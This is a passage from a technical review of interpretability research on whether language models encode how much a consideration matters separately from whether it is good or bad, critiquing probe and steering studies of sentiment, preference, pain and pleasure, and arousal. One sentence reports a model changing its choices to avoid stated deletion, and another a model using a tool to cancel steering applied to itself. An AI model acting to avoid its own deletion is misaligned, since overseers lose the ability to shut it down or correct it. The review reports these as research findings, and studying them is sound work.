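Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. They filled a film-review template with positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or negative ones ("horrible", "hated") and used five methods to find the axis separating the two groups. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five axes had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so the methods had evidently found much the same axis. An axis fitted to only sixty English adjectives gave sensible readings even on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

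The model also used the axis. When Tigges and colleagues ablated it while the model classified one-sentence film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. A loss of that size would take a classifier from 90% accuracy to about 60%. Ablating the axis only at commas caused nearly half of the loss, because the model gathers the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation that follows it.

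This experiment probably could not have revealed weight, because every adjective in the template was clearly positive or clearly negative, and a good-minus-bad comparison cancels weight. The film reviews came with graded human ratings, but Tigges and colleagues reduced these to two classes. They also found that the middle of the scale held mostly neutral words, rather than words that became gradually less positive or negative. Distance from the centre may therefore be a poor measure of how good or bad something is, even on a scale that separates good from bad well.

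Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) show how much of sentiment lies off the shared axis in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, with a good outcome and a bad outcome, in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the bad version's activation from the good version's.

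Averaged over many events, these differences lined up closely with the shared axis, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975 for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. For a typical single pair, however, the axis accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. At 20%, for example, a difference of length 10 extends √20 ≈ 4.5 along the axis and √80 ≈ 8.9 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts point in different directions for different events, so averaging removes most of them.

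Part of the remainder encoded tone and audience. Steering a Llama model with the tone components changed its tone as intended in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the target sentiment.

Du and colleagues subtracted bad from good within each tone, which cancels weight in this remainder too, even though enthusiastic writing is more intense than restrained writing. Adding the two activations and comparing the sums across tones would have avoided this. But the sums would still measure how intense the wording is, which can differ from how much the content matters, as when a restrained letter contains terrible news.

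### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the boldest claim for a single scale. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the axis along which its activations varied most. That axis accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and positions on it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers.

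The same axis worked for different kinds of judgement. Scores on it correlated at 0.96 with scores on an axis for whether words are positive or negative, and at 0.995 with scores on an axis for whether claims like "'a' comes before 'b'" are true. Steering the model along the axis changed its verdicts, and it then often wrote bad arguments for the new ones. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in all eight models they tested.

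This scale is signed, but it is not quite the same as the signed value in Maya's table. A model's agreement that "a" comes before "b" can be very firm even when nothing depends on it, so an extreme score is evidence of firm agreement but only weak evidence of importance.

Lu and colleagues also mention, as a preliminary result, that the second-strongest axis seems to encode "evaluative intensity". This intensity is how strongly the model supports or opposes a statement, so as a measure of weight it has the same problem as before. A single signed scale could also produce this axis if activations ran from strong opposition to strong support along an arch instead of a straight line. The second axis would then measure height on the arch, which separates the two ends from the middle. A better test would use statements that the model supports equally firmly but that differ in importance.

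### Preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from what models choose. They collected 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, coding questions, stories and harmful requests, and repeatedly asked a model which of two tasks it would complete. They then gave each task a utility, a number chosen so that differences between utilities predict the choices. In the Thurstonian model they used, each task has an average utility μ and a variability σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

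P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A value of 0 inside the brackets gives a probability of 50%, and a value of 1 gives 84%.

Next, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the activation at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.83 and 0.87, on topics left out of training.

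A probe like this might only recognise types of task. To check, Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play a sadist who enjoys suffering and is disgusted by constructive work. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic and recorded the probe's score after a response that carried out the request. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones with no persona prompt, but 1.15 higher under the sadist prompt. A comparison probe trained on a separate text encoder still scored them 1.01 lower under the sadist prompt, so the content of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap only shrank towards zero.

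The reversal suggests that the probe measures how good a task is by the standards of the character the model is playing. It also suggests a test for weight that nobody seems to have tried. Cruelty matters a great deal to both a kind character and a sadist, but it counts in opposite directions for them. Neither may care how someone formats a table. A weight probe should therefore score cruelty high and formatting low under both personas. Researchers would need to include several unrelated topics that matter to both characters, or the probe might just detect harm.

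Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the probe's vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the average activation length, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering also worked when Gemma played other characters, and could make the sadist choose a helpful task. The same method barely changed Qwen's choices, even though the probe was more accurate in Qwen.

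Ablation gave a very different result for preference than for sentiment. Removing the preference axis from Gemma's activations changed only 1% to 2% of its choices, whereas removing a random axis changed 4% to 25%. Gemma apparently doesn't need this axis to choose, probably because other parts of the activation carry the same information. So although steering along the axis can control Gemma's choices, the support for a single scale is weaker than the steering result suggests.

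These experiments could not have found weight, because the probe was trained only to predict utility, a signed total for the whole task. The utility of a job offer would combine Maya's debts, the pool, the software and her father in one number.

### Confidence that things are going well

In reinforcement learning, "value" instead means the reward a system can expect from its current position. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for this quantity in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 conversations that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a guessing game. The player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets only +1 or −1 as feedback. Eventually the player works out the rule and then succeeds every time.

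Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after that discovery and split it at the word or mark that satisfied the rule. They subtracted the average activation before the split from the average after it, which gave a vector that contrasts text written once success is assured with text written just before. On 25 new rules, the vector separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC above 0.95.

The axis also tracked confidence in other settings. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen's activations scored higher on it when the text had the model say its answer was correct. Scores dropped just before the model backtracked with words like "Wait". Steering towards high value reduced backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it. On programming problems, low-value steering produced longer solutions with rambling comments.

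Jiang and colleagues found that training could attach value to an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". They made copies of the model favour a particular word using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Across 50 copies, the favoured word had the highest value score among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%. But raising the score of a word in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable an option is.

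Expected reward depends on both the chance of success and the size of the reward. A 90% chance of winning 1 point and a 9% chance of winning 10 points both have an expected reward of 0.9 points. In the guessing game, the reward was always one point, so only the chance of success varied. But the model could be equally confident when it tells Maya how to care for her father and when it tells her how to format her CV, even though her father's care matters more. An experiment on weight would have to vary how much is at stake while keeping the chance of success fixed.

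Another experiment seems to support a single scale more directly. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a critical review of this research, describes how Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to find its way through a text maze with rewarding and penalising tiles. They computed one vector for paths that ended on a reward and another for paths that ended on a penalty, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Williams takes this to suggest that the vectors are opposite ends of one dimension.

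But the way the researchers computed the vectors may account for much of this. As Williams describes it, they subtracted the average of all other paths from each group, so the penalties were part of the baseline for the rewards and vice versa. Suppose that the model has two unrelated axes, one for good and one for bad, and that a third of the paths end on each kind of tile:

| Path ends on | Average activation | Minus the average of the other two |
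|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Penalty | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Ordinary tile | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The reward and penalty vectors in the last column have a cosine similarity of −0.8, even though the underlying axes are at right angles. Subtracting only the ordinary paths would avoid this mismatch and give a similarity of 0.

### Valence with the words held fixed

A steering vector can change a model's choices by changing what the model writes before choosing. Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment to rule this out in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They used short first-person passages about four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in work, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). Their vector is the average activation for the pleasant passages minus the average for the unpleasant ones, after removing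 the ten main axes of variation in neutral text.

The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names such as K7 and M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences on each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model only during visits to one of the zones. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. They measured the choice as log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone), which is zero when both are equally likely. More positive steering made the model write more positively about the steered zone and choose it more often.

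To rule out the wording of the descriptions as the cause, they had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the same text through the model again and steered only while it processed one zone. The only difference was now in the key-value cache, where language models keep intermediate results for earlier tokens. The choice still followed the steering, and it shifted further as the steering got stronger. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

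Two further results match what signed value predicts. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model where they had detected it, so the steering had not merely made one name more likely as an answer. The effect also persisted when the visits contained no description. A pure weight vector should have no effect there, because an empty zone has no good or bad points to amplify.

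The models also seem to have associated pleasantness with the zone itself. In three models, steering during another person's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits.

Berg and Kaiser also built control vectors for large versus small, fast versus slow, and indoors versus outdoors. These were nearly at right angles to the valence vector, with cosine similarities between -0.07 and 0.07. At the same strength, they had smaller effects on choice than the valence vector in the five models that showed the main effect. Some moved the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which suggests that the models tend to avoid being steered in any direction.

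Size and importance are different things, so a "large versus small" axis doesn't necessarily measure weight. The firm's enormous car park has no bearing on whether Maya should move, while a small lump on her father's neck could outweigh everything else. But people also talk about "big" decisions and "small" problems, so the two axes may overlap. To find out, a researcher would need examples of large and small things that matter and of large and small things that don't.

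Even if a vector represents importance and is at a right angle to the valence vector, that does not show that the model uses importance. The zones could be used to test this. If the model does use importance, steering with the vector should make a mildly pleasant zone more attractive and a mildly unpleasant one less attractive.

In the last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for cancelling the steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering, and about 7% under random steering. But it did not significantly increase its use of a second tool that let it apply positive steering to itself. A single scale could produce this asymmetry if the model acts only below some threshold, but so could separate systems for good and bad.

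### Good and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for separate systems, from experiments on three small Llama and Qwen models. Venkatesh wrote prompts in sets of three. In one set, the speaker is accepted into a PhD programme, is rejected from it, or receives an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's next-word prediction shifted towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "okay" and "sorry".

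The layer with the largest effect was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news, but 14% to 27% of the way through for bad news. In a model with 36 layers, those ranges are roughly layers 19 to 24 and layers 5 to 10. Venkatesh concludes that good and bad are distinct processes rather than two ends of one axis. This would fit the account with one axis for how good something is and another for how bad. If that account is right, a probe for total weight could work only at layers where both axes are available.

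There are two reasons for doubt. Words like "rejected" may be easier to recognise early, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Venkatesh also defines the peak as the layer with the maximum effect, without specifying whether to ignore the sign. Copying bad news into a neutral prompt should lower the score, so the most important layer should have the most negative effect. If the calculation kept the sign, the supposed peak for bad news would be the layer where copying lowered the score least.

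If anything, the steering results favour a single scale from bad to good. Adding a vector made from good news moved 92% to 100% of neutral prompts towards the positive words, and subtracting it moved 70% to 84% of them the other way. The vector made from bad news worked poorly, and in the Llama model it had the opposite of the expected effect. But most of the "negative" words in the main test were flat, such as "noted" and "fine", so subtracting the good-news vector might have made the model less warm without making it more negative.

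These prompts also could not separate weight from direction. Being accepted, being rejected and getting an email about the application all matter, so comparing either outcome with the email removes much of the importance that the outcome and the email share.

### What a score of zero means

In utility data, a score of zero may have no meaning, even if it comes from a nearly perfect probe for signed value. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) notes that utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, so you can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing the preferences they describe. Three tasks with utilities of −2, 0 and 2 could equally have utilities of 0, 2 and 4. Dropping the minus signs to get weights would give 2, 0 and 2 in the first case and 0, 2 and 4 in the second. Gilg and colleagues fitted their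 utilities from choices, so their zero is arbitrary in this way.

Researchers can try to fix the zero. Ren and colleagues, whose work Williams also reviews, used a method for locating an absolute zero point, so that positive utilities are good and negative ones bad. But a true zero still has two possible meanings. Compare Maya's job offer with the offer of a desk by the window, which has slightly better light and a slight draught:

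| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against | Signed total | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the job | 9 + 2 | 9 + 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Taking the desk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A sensible adviser would see that Maya needs to think hard, and perhaps ask whether her sister could help, while the desk needs almost no thought. The signed total is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Separate totals for good and bad, (11, 11) and (1, 1), would distinguish them, and so would a weight axis.

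Gilg and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave models prompts such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and then offered a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices, so the probe followed the net result of the conflict. They did not check whether anything in the activations distinguished a character who was torn from one who was indifferent to both cheese and maths.

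The variability σ in the Thurstonian model might indicate how much the considerations matter. Suppose that each weight fluctuates independently by 10% from one choice to the next. The signed total for Maya's job then has a standard deviation of √(0.9² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.3, compared with about 0.14 for the desk. An option with strong reasons on both sides would therefore have a much higher σ than a trivial one, even with the same average utility. Williams reports that Ren and colleagues trained probes to predict both average utility and σ from activations. But σ would also be high for an option that confuses the model, so a probe for σ would not necessarily measure weight.

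Venkatesh's materials contain sentences for a simpler test. "I received my biopsy results from the clinic" and "I went to the library and borrowed a book today" are both neutral, but the first plainly matters and the second hardly does. A probe for signed value should score both near zero, while a probe for weight should score the biopsy sentence much higher than the library one. The weight probe should also give high scores to both a benign result and a malignant one.

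## Stated intensity: experiments with pain and pleasure

Pain and pleasure suit an experiment on weight because the same words of degree, such as "mild" and "intense", apply to both. Williams treats sign and degree as separate requirements for a state that works like pleasure or pain, and leaves open whether one two-sided axis or two one-sided axes would supply them. Bianco and Shiller's *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) comes closest to measuring both inside a language model. Their probes recovered which feeling a prompt mentioned and its stated intensity. But Bianco and Shiller did not check whether the intensities of pain and pleasure lie on a shared axis, as a weight axis would require.

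### A game with points, pain and pleasure

The task comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its goal is to score as many as it can. In the pain version, the prompt adds that choosing 3 will bring momentary pain. In the pleasure version, it adds that choosing 2 will bring momentary pleasure. The model can therefore avoid the pain or get the pleasure by giving up one point. The prompt states the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and to "exhilarating" for pleasure.

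Keeling and colleagues ran each version fifty times on nine models. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine chose 3 every time. When the prompt rated pain on a number scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 if the pain was slight and mostly avoided 3 once the pain passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even slight pain and nearly always ignored pleasure. Seven of the nine models responded more to pain than to pleasure, so a pain of 5 and a pleasure of 5 may not have equal weight.

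Keeling and colleagues suspect that some models did not rank the intensity phrases as intended. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". It also gave up a point more readily for "extremely mild" pleasure than for "mild" pleasure. If they are right, a probe trained on the intended ranks would be learning from wrong labels.

Bianco and Shiller used the same prompts with Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with nine billion parameters and 42 layers. They first checked how it played:

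| Prompt | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| Pain, in numbers | 99.2% | 0% |
| Pain, in phrases | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Pleasure, in numbers | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Pleasure, in phrases | 0.25% | 99.25% |

Each row pools all the intensities and is close to 0% or 100%, so intensity made almost no difference to Gemma's choices. Gemma reacted to the mention of pain, but to pleasure only when it came with a number. The probabilities behind the choices may still have shifted a little with intensity, but Gemma's behaviour gives little sign that it uses intensity, which makes it an awkward model for studying how intensity is used.

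### What the probes measured

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Bianco and Shiller read activations in the first sixteen layers (numbered 0 to 15), from the output of each part and from the residual stream before and after each layer. Their main results come from the last token of the prompt.

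A probe for pain versus pleasure had an AUROC of 1.00 in all four places, starting in layer 0 or layer 1. A comparison probe, fitted to counts of the words and word pairs in each prompt without using the model, had an AUROC of 0.259, or 0.741 with its answers reversed.

That baseline is implausibly low. Every pain prompt contains the word "pain" and no pleasure prompt does, so counting words should separate the two perfectly. A score below chance suggests an error in fitting or scoring the baseline, so the gap between 0.741 and 1.00 is no evidence that the activations contain more information than the words do. Bianco and Shiller are also cautious, and say that the perfect score is compatible with strong cues in the wording.

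For intensity on the number scale, the best R² at the last token was 0.800 for pain, in the attention output of layer 15, and 0.825 for pleasure, in the attention output of layer 10. The best R² in the residual stream was about 0.65 for pain and about 0.64 for pleasure. For the phrases, Bianco and Shiller used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts the phrases in the intended order. The best correlation was 0.738 for pain and 0.857 for pleasure.

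Bianco and Shiller gave pains negative values and pleasures positive ones, so the probe learned to predict signed value (v) rather than weight (m). These numbers therefore don't show that the model represents weight apart from direction. Reporting pain and pleasure separately doesn't fix this, because within either group a probe for signed value does exactly as well as one for weight.

The prompts would have allowed a better test, because they already cross ten pains and ten pleasures with intensities from 1 to 10. A linear probe trained to predict unsigned intensity across all twenty could not succeed by reading signed value alone. Bianco and Shiller did not run this test or the transfer test described earlier, in which a probe is trained on pain and tried on pleasure. Neither would have needed new prompts.

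Success on either test would still have been ambiguous, because the answer is in the prompt. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read the size of a number from the activations of models with seven or eight billion parameters. On simple prompts that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, the probes' R² was above 0.998. A probe that reads the "7" in "pain ranked 7" would work equally well on "pleasure ranked 7" and on "room 7". A probe could also recognize the phrases by their wording, since seven of the eight are the same for pain and pleasure.

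Yuchi and colleagues also found that these probes can depend heavily on format. Probes trained on one notation had an R² of only 0.56 and 0.34 when tested on the other. So a probe for intensity might fail on new wording even if the model represents intensity, because the probe has learned only one way of writing it.

The experiments also used few prompts, with ten per feeling on the number scale and eight on the phrase scale. An activation in Gemma's residual stream has 3,584 numbers, and a linear probe has a multiplier for each, so it can usually fit ten values exactly even if the intensities are random. Fitting methods that penalise large multipliers may stop short of an exact fit, but then the R² depends partly on the strength of the penalty. Bianco and Shiller scored their probes on the same prompts they used to fit them, and state that they make no claim about new ones. The figures above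 are also the best from 64 probes, which covered four places in each of sixteen layers.

### What the interventions changed

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of emotion probes, points out that an accurate probe does not guarantee that steering along its axis will work. Bianco and Shiller therefore also intervened on the activations. They subtracted the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure, scaled the resulting vector to length 1, and added ε times this vector at the last token, with ε ranging from −200 to +200.

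They measured the effect on a margin, the model's score for answering "2" minus its score for answering "3", before the model converts scores into probabilities. A margin x makes the probability of 2, when the choice is between 2 and 3,

p = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

The margin without steering was 1.25, so p was about 78%. Steering at layer 15 had these effects:

| ε | Margin | Change | Probability of 2 over 3 |
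|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −0.31 | −1.56 | 42% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 78% |
| +200 | 2.19 | +0.94 | 90% |

Steering with the pleasure-minus-pain vector did not change the margin on average between −2 and +2. Steering along the axis that directly separates the scores for "2" and "3" changed it by +49.8 and −59.2 at the same extremes. The steering code therefore worked, and the pleasure-minus-pain vector was very weak by comparison.

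Results at other layers were inconsistent. At layer 14, the effects were +1.19 and −1.03 in the residual stream and +2.00 and −2.19 in the attention output. At layer 13 they reversed, so adding the vector lowered the margin by 0.69 and subtracting it raised the margin by 0.56. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the model re-encodes the information as it passes through the layers. A vector that merely disturbs the computation could also produce this inconsistency, and they did not steer with random vectors of the same length to rule that out.

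Two further experiments at layer 15 tested whether the model's output depended on the information there. Replacing the whole activation at the last token with the average for pain or for pleasure changed nothing. Ablating the pleasure-minus-pain vector lowered the margin by 0.125. Bianco and Shiller take these results to mean that the relevant information is spread over many parts of the model. The first result may have a simpler explanation. Layer 15 is little more than a third of the way through Gemma, and the 26 layers after it can still retrieve information about the pain or pleasure from earlier tokens.

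The ablation effect may be close to zero. Every margin in the paper is a multiple of 1/32, up to the rounding of the printed digits, which suggests that the model ran in a low-precision number format. In such a format, scores of a typical size can change only in steps of about 0.06 or 0.125, so the ablation moved the margin by one or two steps. Steps this large might also hide small effects of steering near zero. The summary of the steering results lists 38 readings, two for each of nineteen values of ε, so the curves may come from only two prompts.

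A deeper problem is that the experiment varied whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, but not which option it favoured. Pain always came with option 3, giving a reason to avoid 3, and pleasure always came with option 2, giving a reason to choose 2. When the choice is between 2 and 3, both count in the same direction, for 2 and against 3.

The most likely explanation for the steering result is that the vector also contains the difference between "if you select 2" and "if you select 3", which separates the two sets of prompts just as perfectly as pleasure and pain do. If adding the vector made the described feeling more pleasant, it should push the model towards 2 in the pleasure prompts, because the reward for choosing 2 would be better, and towards 3 in the pain prompts, because 3 would hurt less. These effects should largely cancel when averaged over both sets, but the average moved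 towards 2.

Bianco and Shiller steered only with the vector for sign, so even a strong and consistent effect would not have shown whether the model has an axis for intensity that it uses when choosing.

They discuss many of these limits themselves. They stress that they studied only one model, one template and 16 of the 42 layers, and that several interventions used few prompts and have no error bars. They also note that very large additions may push activations outside their normal range, and that a change in the margin need not change the answer. They recommend testing paraphrases, rearranging the options, replacing the words "pain" and "pleasure" with symbols, and training on numbers while testing on phrases. An experiment on weight would need all of this, plus a few things their question did not require.

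### A follow-up experiment

The first requirement is a model whose choices vary with intensity. Command R+ is a candidate because its parameters are public and it was the only model that Keeling and colleagues found to trade points against both pain and pleasure on both scales. Newer open models may do better, but they need screening first. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with prospects such as deletion, reduced computing power and free time. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and prospect showed a large and orderly response to intensity. Claude Opus 4.1 switched its choice as soon as the stated level of deletion rose from 0 to 1, so it responded to the presence of a threat rather than its size.

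The game should label its options A and B instead of using digits, so that intensities and answers don't share symbols. Each prompt would attach a pain or a pleasure to one option. Each feeling would occur equally often with A and B, and each option would be worth more points in half of the prompts. With intensities from 0 to 10, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 11 = 88 prompts for each wording. The game should keep the zero level, which Mikaelson and colleagues included because the prompt then contains all the usual words but no actual penalty or reward, so a model that still avoids the option is reacting to the words.

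To match pains and pleasures by weight, the experimenter can vary the points and find how many the model will give up to avoid each pain or get each pleasure. If it will give up three points to avoid a pain of 4 and three to get a pleasure of 7, those two are better matched than a pain of 5 and a pleasure of 5.

The prompts need to convey intensity in at least three forms. Besides the numbers and the phrases, some prompts should describe events without stating their intensity, such as a stubbed toe or a kidney stone for pain, and a cool drink on a hot day or a reunion with a missing child for pleasure. The probe would be trained on some forms and tested on another that was left out of training.

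Earlier studies have tested intensity on new words. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, ranked adjectives such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" by intensity, using vectors from BERT, an early language model. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* (2024) applied the method to later models. It computed an intensity vector from the mildest and most extreme adjectives in one dataset and used it to rank those in another. As with tone, a stronger word doesn't necessarily describe something that matters more.

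New wording makes the transfer test much more informative. Suppose a probe trains on pains stated in numbers. The table gives the ideal slope when the probe is tested on pleasures:

| What the probe reads | Pleasures stated in numbers | Pleasures described as events |
|---|---|---|
| Signed value | −1 | −1 |
| The printed number | +1 | 0 |
| Weight | +1 | +1 |

Only the last column distinguishes a weight axis from a probe that just detects the stated number. A real model would probably give mixed results. A failure in that column would call for a second probe trained on pains and pleasures together.

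*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) uses controls that these experiments could adapt. Tagliabue and colleagues computed a pain vector in 25 open models, choosing the layer by testing on held-out sentences. On held-out, freely worded sentences, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The vector also separated pain from intensely positive experiences in every model, so it was not just detecting intensity. A probe for weight should instead score both highly. The paper also includes sentences about injuries that cause no pain. Adding "under anaesthetic" to a sentence about a broken finger keeps the alarming words but removes the pain, so a probe for pain intensity should give it a low score. It would also help to refit every probe with the intensities shuffled, to see how well a probe can score on meaningless labels.

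For steering, the experimenter needs an intensity vector (strong feelings minus weak ones, averaged over pain and pleasure) and a sign vector (pleasure minus pain at matched intensities). Each should go in on the tokens that describe the feeling, at doses scaled to the size of the model's activations and alongside random vectors of equal length, as in Berg and Kaiser's work on hidden valence. The table shows which answer each vector should favour, with a third column for a vector that has nothing to do with feelings and simply makes the model more likely to say "A":

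| Prompt | More intense | More pleasant | More likely to say "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain with A | B | A | A |
| Pleasure with A | A | A | A |
| Pain with B | A | B | A |
| Pleasure with B | B | B | A |

The three patterns are all different, so the four rows together distinguish each explanation from the others. Bianco and Shiller's game had only the equivalent of the first and last rows, with 3 as A and 2 as B. In those two rows, a vector for intensity has the same effect as one that makes the model more likely to answer 2.

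The pattern in the first column would be strong evidence that the model uses intensity separately from sign. It would not quite show that the model uses weight, because how much a pain matters also depends on other things, such as how long it lasts. A moderate backache that lasts ten years matters more than an intense cramp that lasts ten seconds, but the game always describes a momentary feeling. A last set of prompts should therefore hold the stated intensity fixed and vary the duration. If the probe's reading rises with duration, and the intensity vector makes a long, dull pain count for more in the choice, the axis tracks something closer to how much the pain matters than to how intense it is.

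## Arousal and emotional significance

Most considerations in a real decision are not feelings with a stated intensity. For example, Maya's new contract might contain a dull sentence about notice periods that determines whether she could come home quickly if her father got worse. That sentence matters a great deal but isn't intense. Research on emotion in language models covers three broader quantities that, like weight, don't depend on whether something is good or bad.

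Arousal is how activated or calm an emotional state is, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Rage and excitement are high in arousal, while sadness and relief are low. Emotional significance is how far a passage describes something that would stir people's feelings. Appraised relevance is a person's own judgement that an event bears on their goals, whether it helps or hinders them. All three often go with weight, but they can come apart from it:

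| Case | Decision | Arousal | Emotional significance | Appraised relevance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dry treaty clause permits nuclear tests | Should the country sign? | Low | Low | High for the negotiators | High |
| A couple quarrel furiously about what to cook for dinner | Should they move house? | High | High | High while it lasts | Low |
| Maya's team wins the cup final | Should she take the job? | High | High | High | None |

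Relevance comes closest to weight, but it concerns a person's goals in general, while weight concerns one decision. Relevance can also be low when weight is high. For example, a famine abroad may have no bearing on Maya's own goals and still weigh heavily when she decides where to donate.

Drama and importance tend to occur together in ordinary text, so a probe that detects drama can be mistaken for one that measures how much a consideration matters. A probe that scores a heated quarrel about dinner above a dry but important treaty clause is not measuring how much they matter.

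### Axes for valence and arousal

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for valence and arousal in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with any of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments, which gave them 27 emotion vectors. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to +1 for valence and for arousal.

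They then computed the principal components of the emotion vectors, which are the perpendicular axes along which the vectors vary most. Finally, they used ridge regression, a fitting method that penalises large weights, to find one weighted sum of the components that predicted the valence ratings and another that predicted the arousal ratings.

In Llama, the first component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component did better than 0.54 for arousal. Fitted sums of components reached 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. But a sum of many components can fit 27 ratings partly by luck. With ten components and no penalty, even random ratings would typically give a correlation of about 0.6.

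In a harder test using new words, Sun and colleagues compared the model's activations for 44,728 English words with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Squaring these correlations shows that the valence axis accounts for about 50% of the variation in human valence ratings, while the arousal axis accounts for about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings.

Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context that single words lack, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the human raters also judged single words. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also found arousal harder to recover than valence. Correlations with arousal were more than twice as high for stories written by a Gemma model as for stories written by Apertus, another open model, whichever of the two models the researchers probed. An arousal axis may therefore partly reflect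 how a particular model writes about strong feelings.

Sun and colleagues also centred the 27 vectors by subtracting the average emotion vector from each one. This could remove a general signal of importance, because it removes whatever all the emotions share and neutral text lacks. In the running example, where the second number is weight, good considerations average (6, 3), bad ones average (−6, 3) and neutral statements are at (0, 0). The average of good and bad is (0, 3), and subtracting it leaves (6, 0) and (−6, 0). Axes built from the centred emotion vectors can distinguish excitement from relief, but they may miss what distinguishes both from indifference.

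Sun and colleagues put the valence and arousal axes at right angles using Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from one vector its overlap with another. Suppose the fitted valence axis is (1, 0) and the fitted arousal axis is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from the arousal axis leaves (0, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the valence axis. The procedure would produce a right angle however much the two overlapped in the model.

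Steering gives better evidence of separation, because the right angle does not guarantee how the model's output will change. Sun and colleagues added the axes to every token's activations while Llama responded to 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model then scored the responses for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. At the strongest setting, the scores changed as follows:

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
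|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
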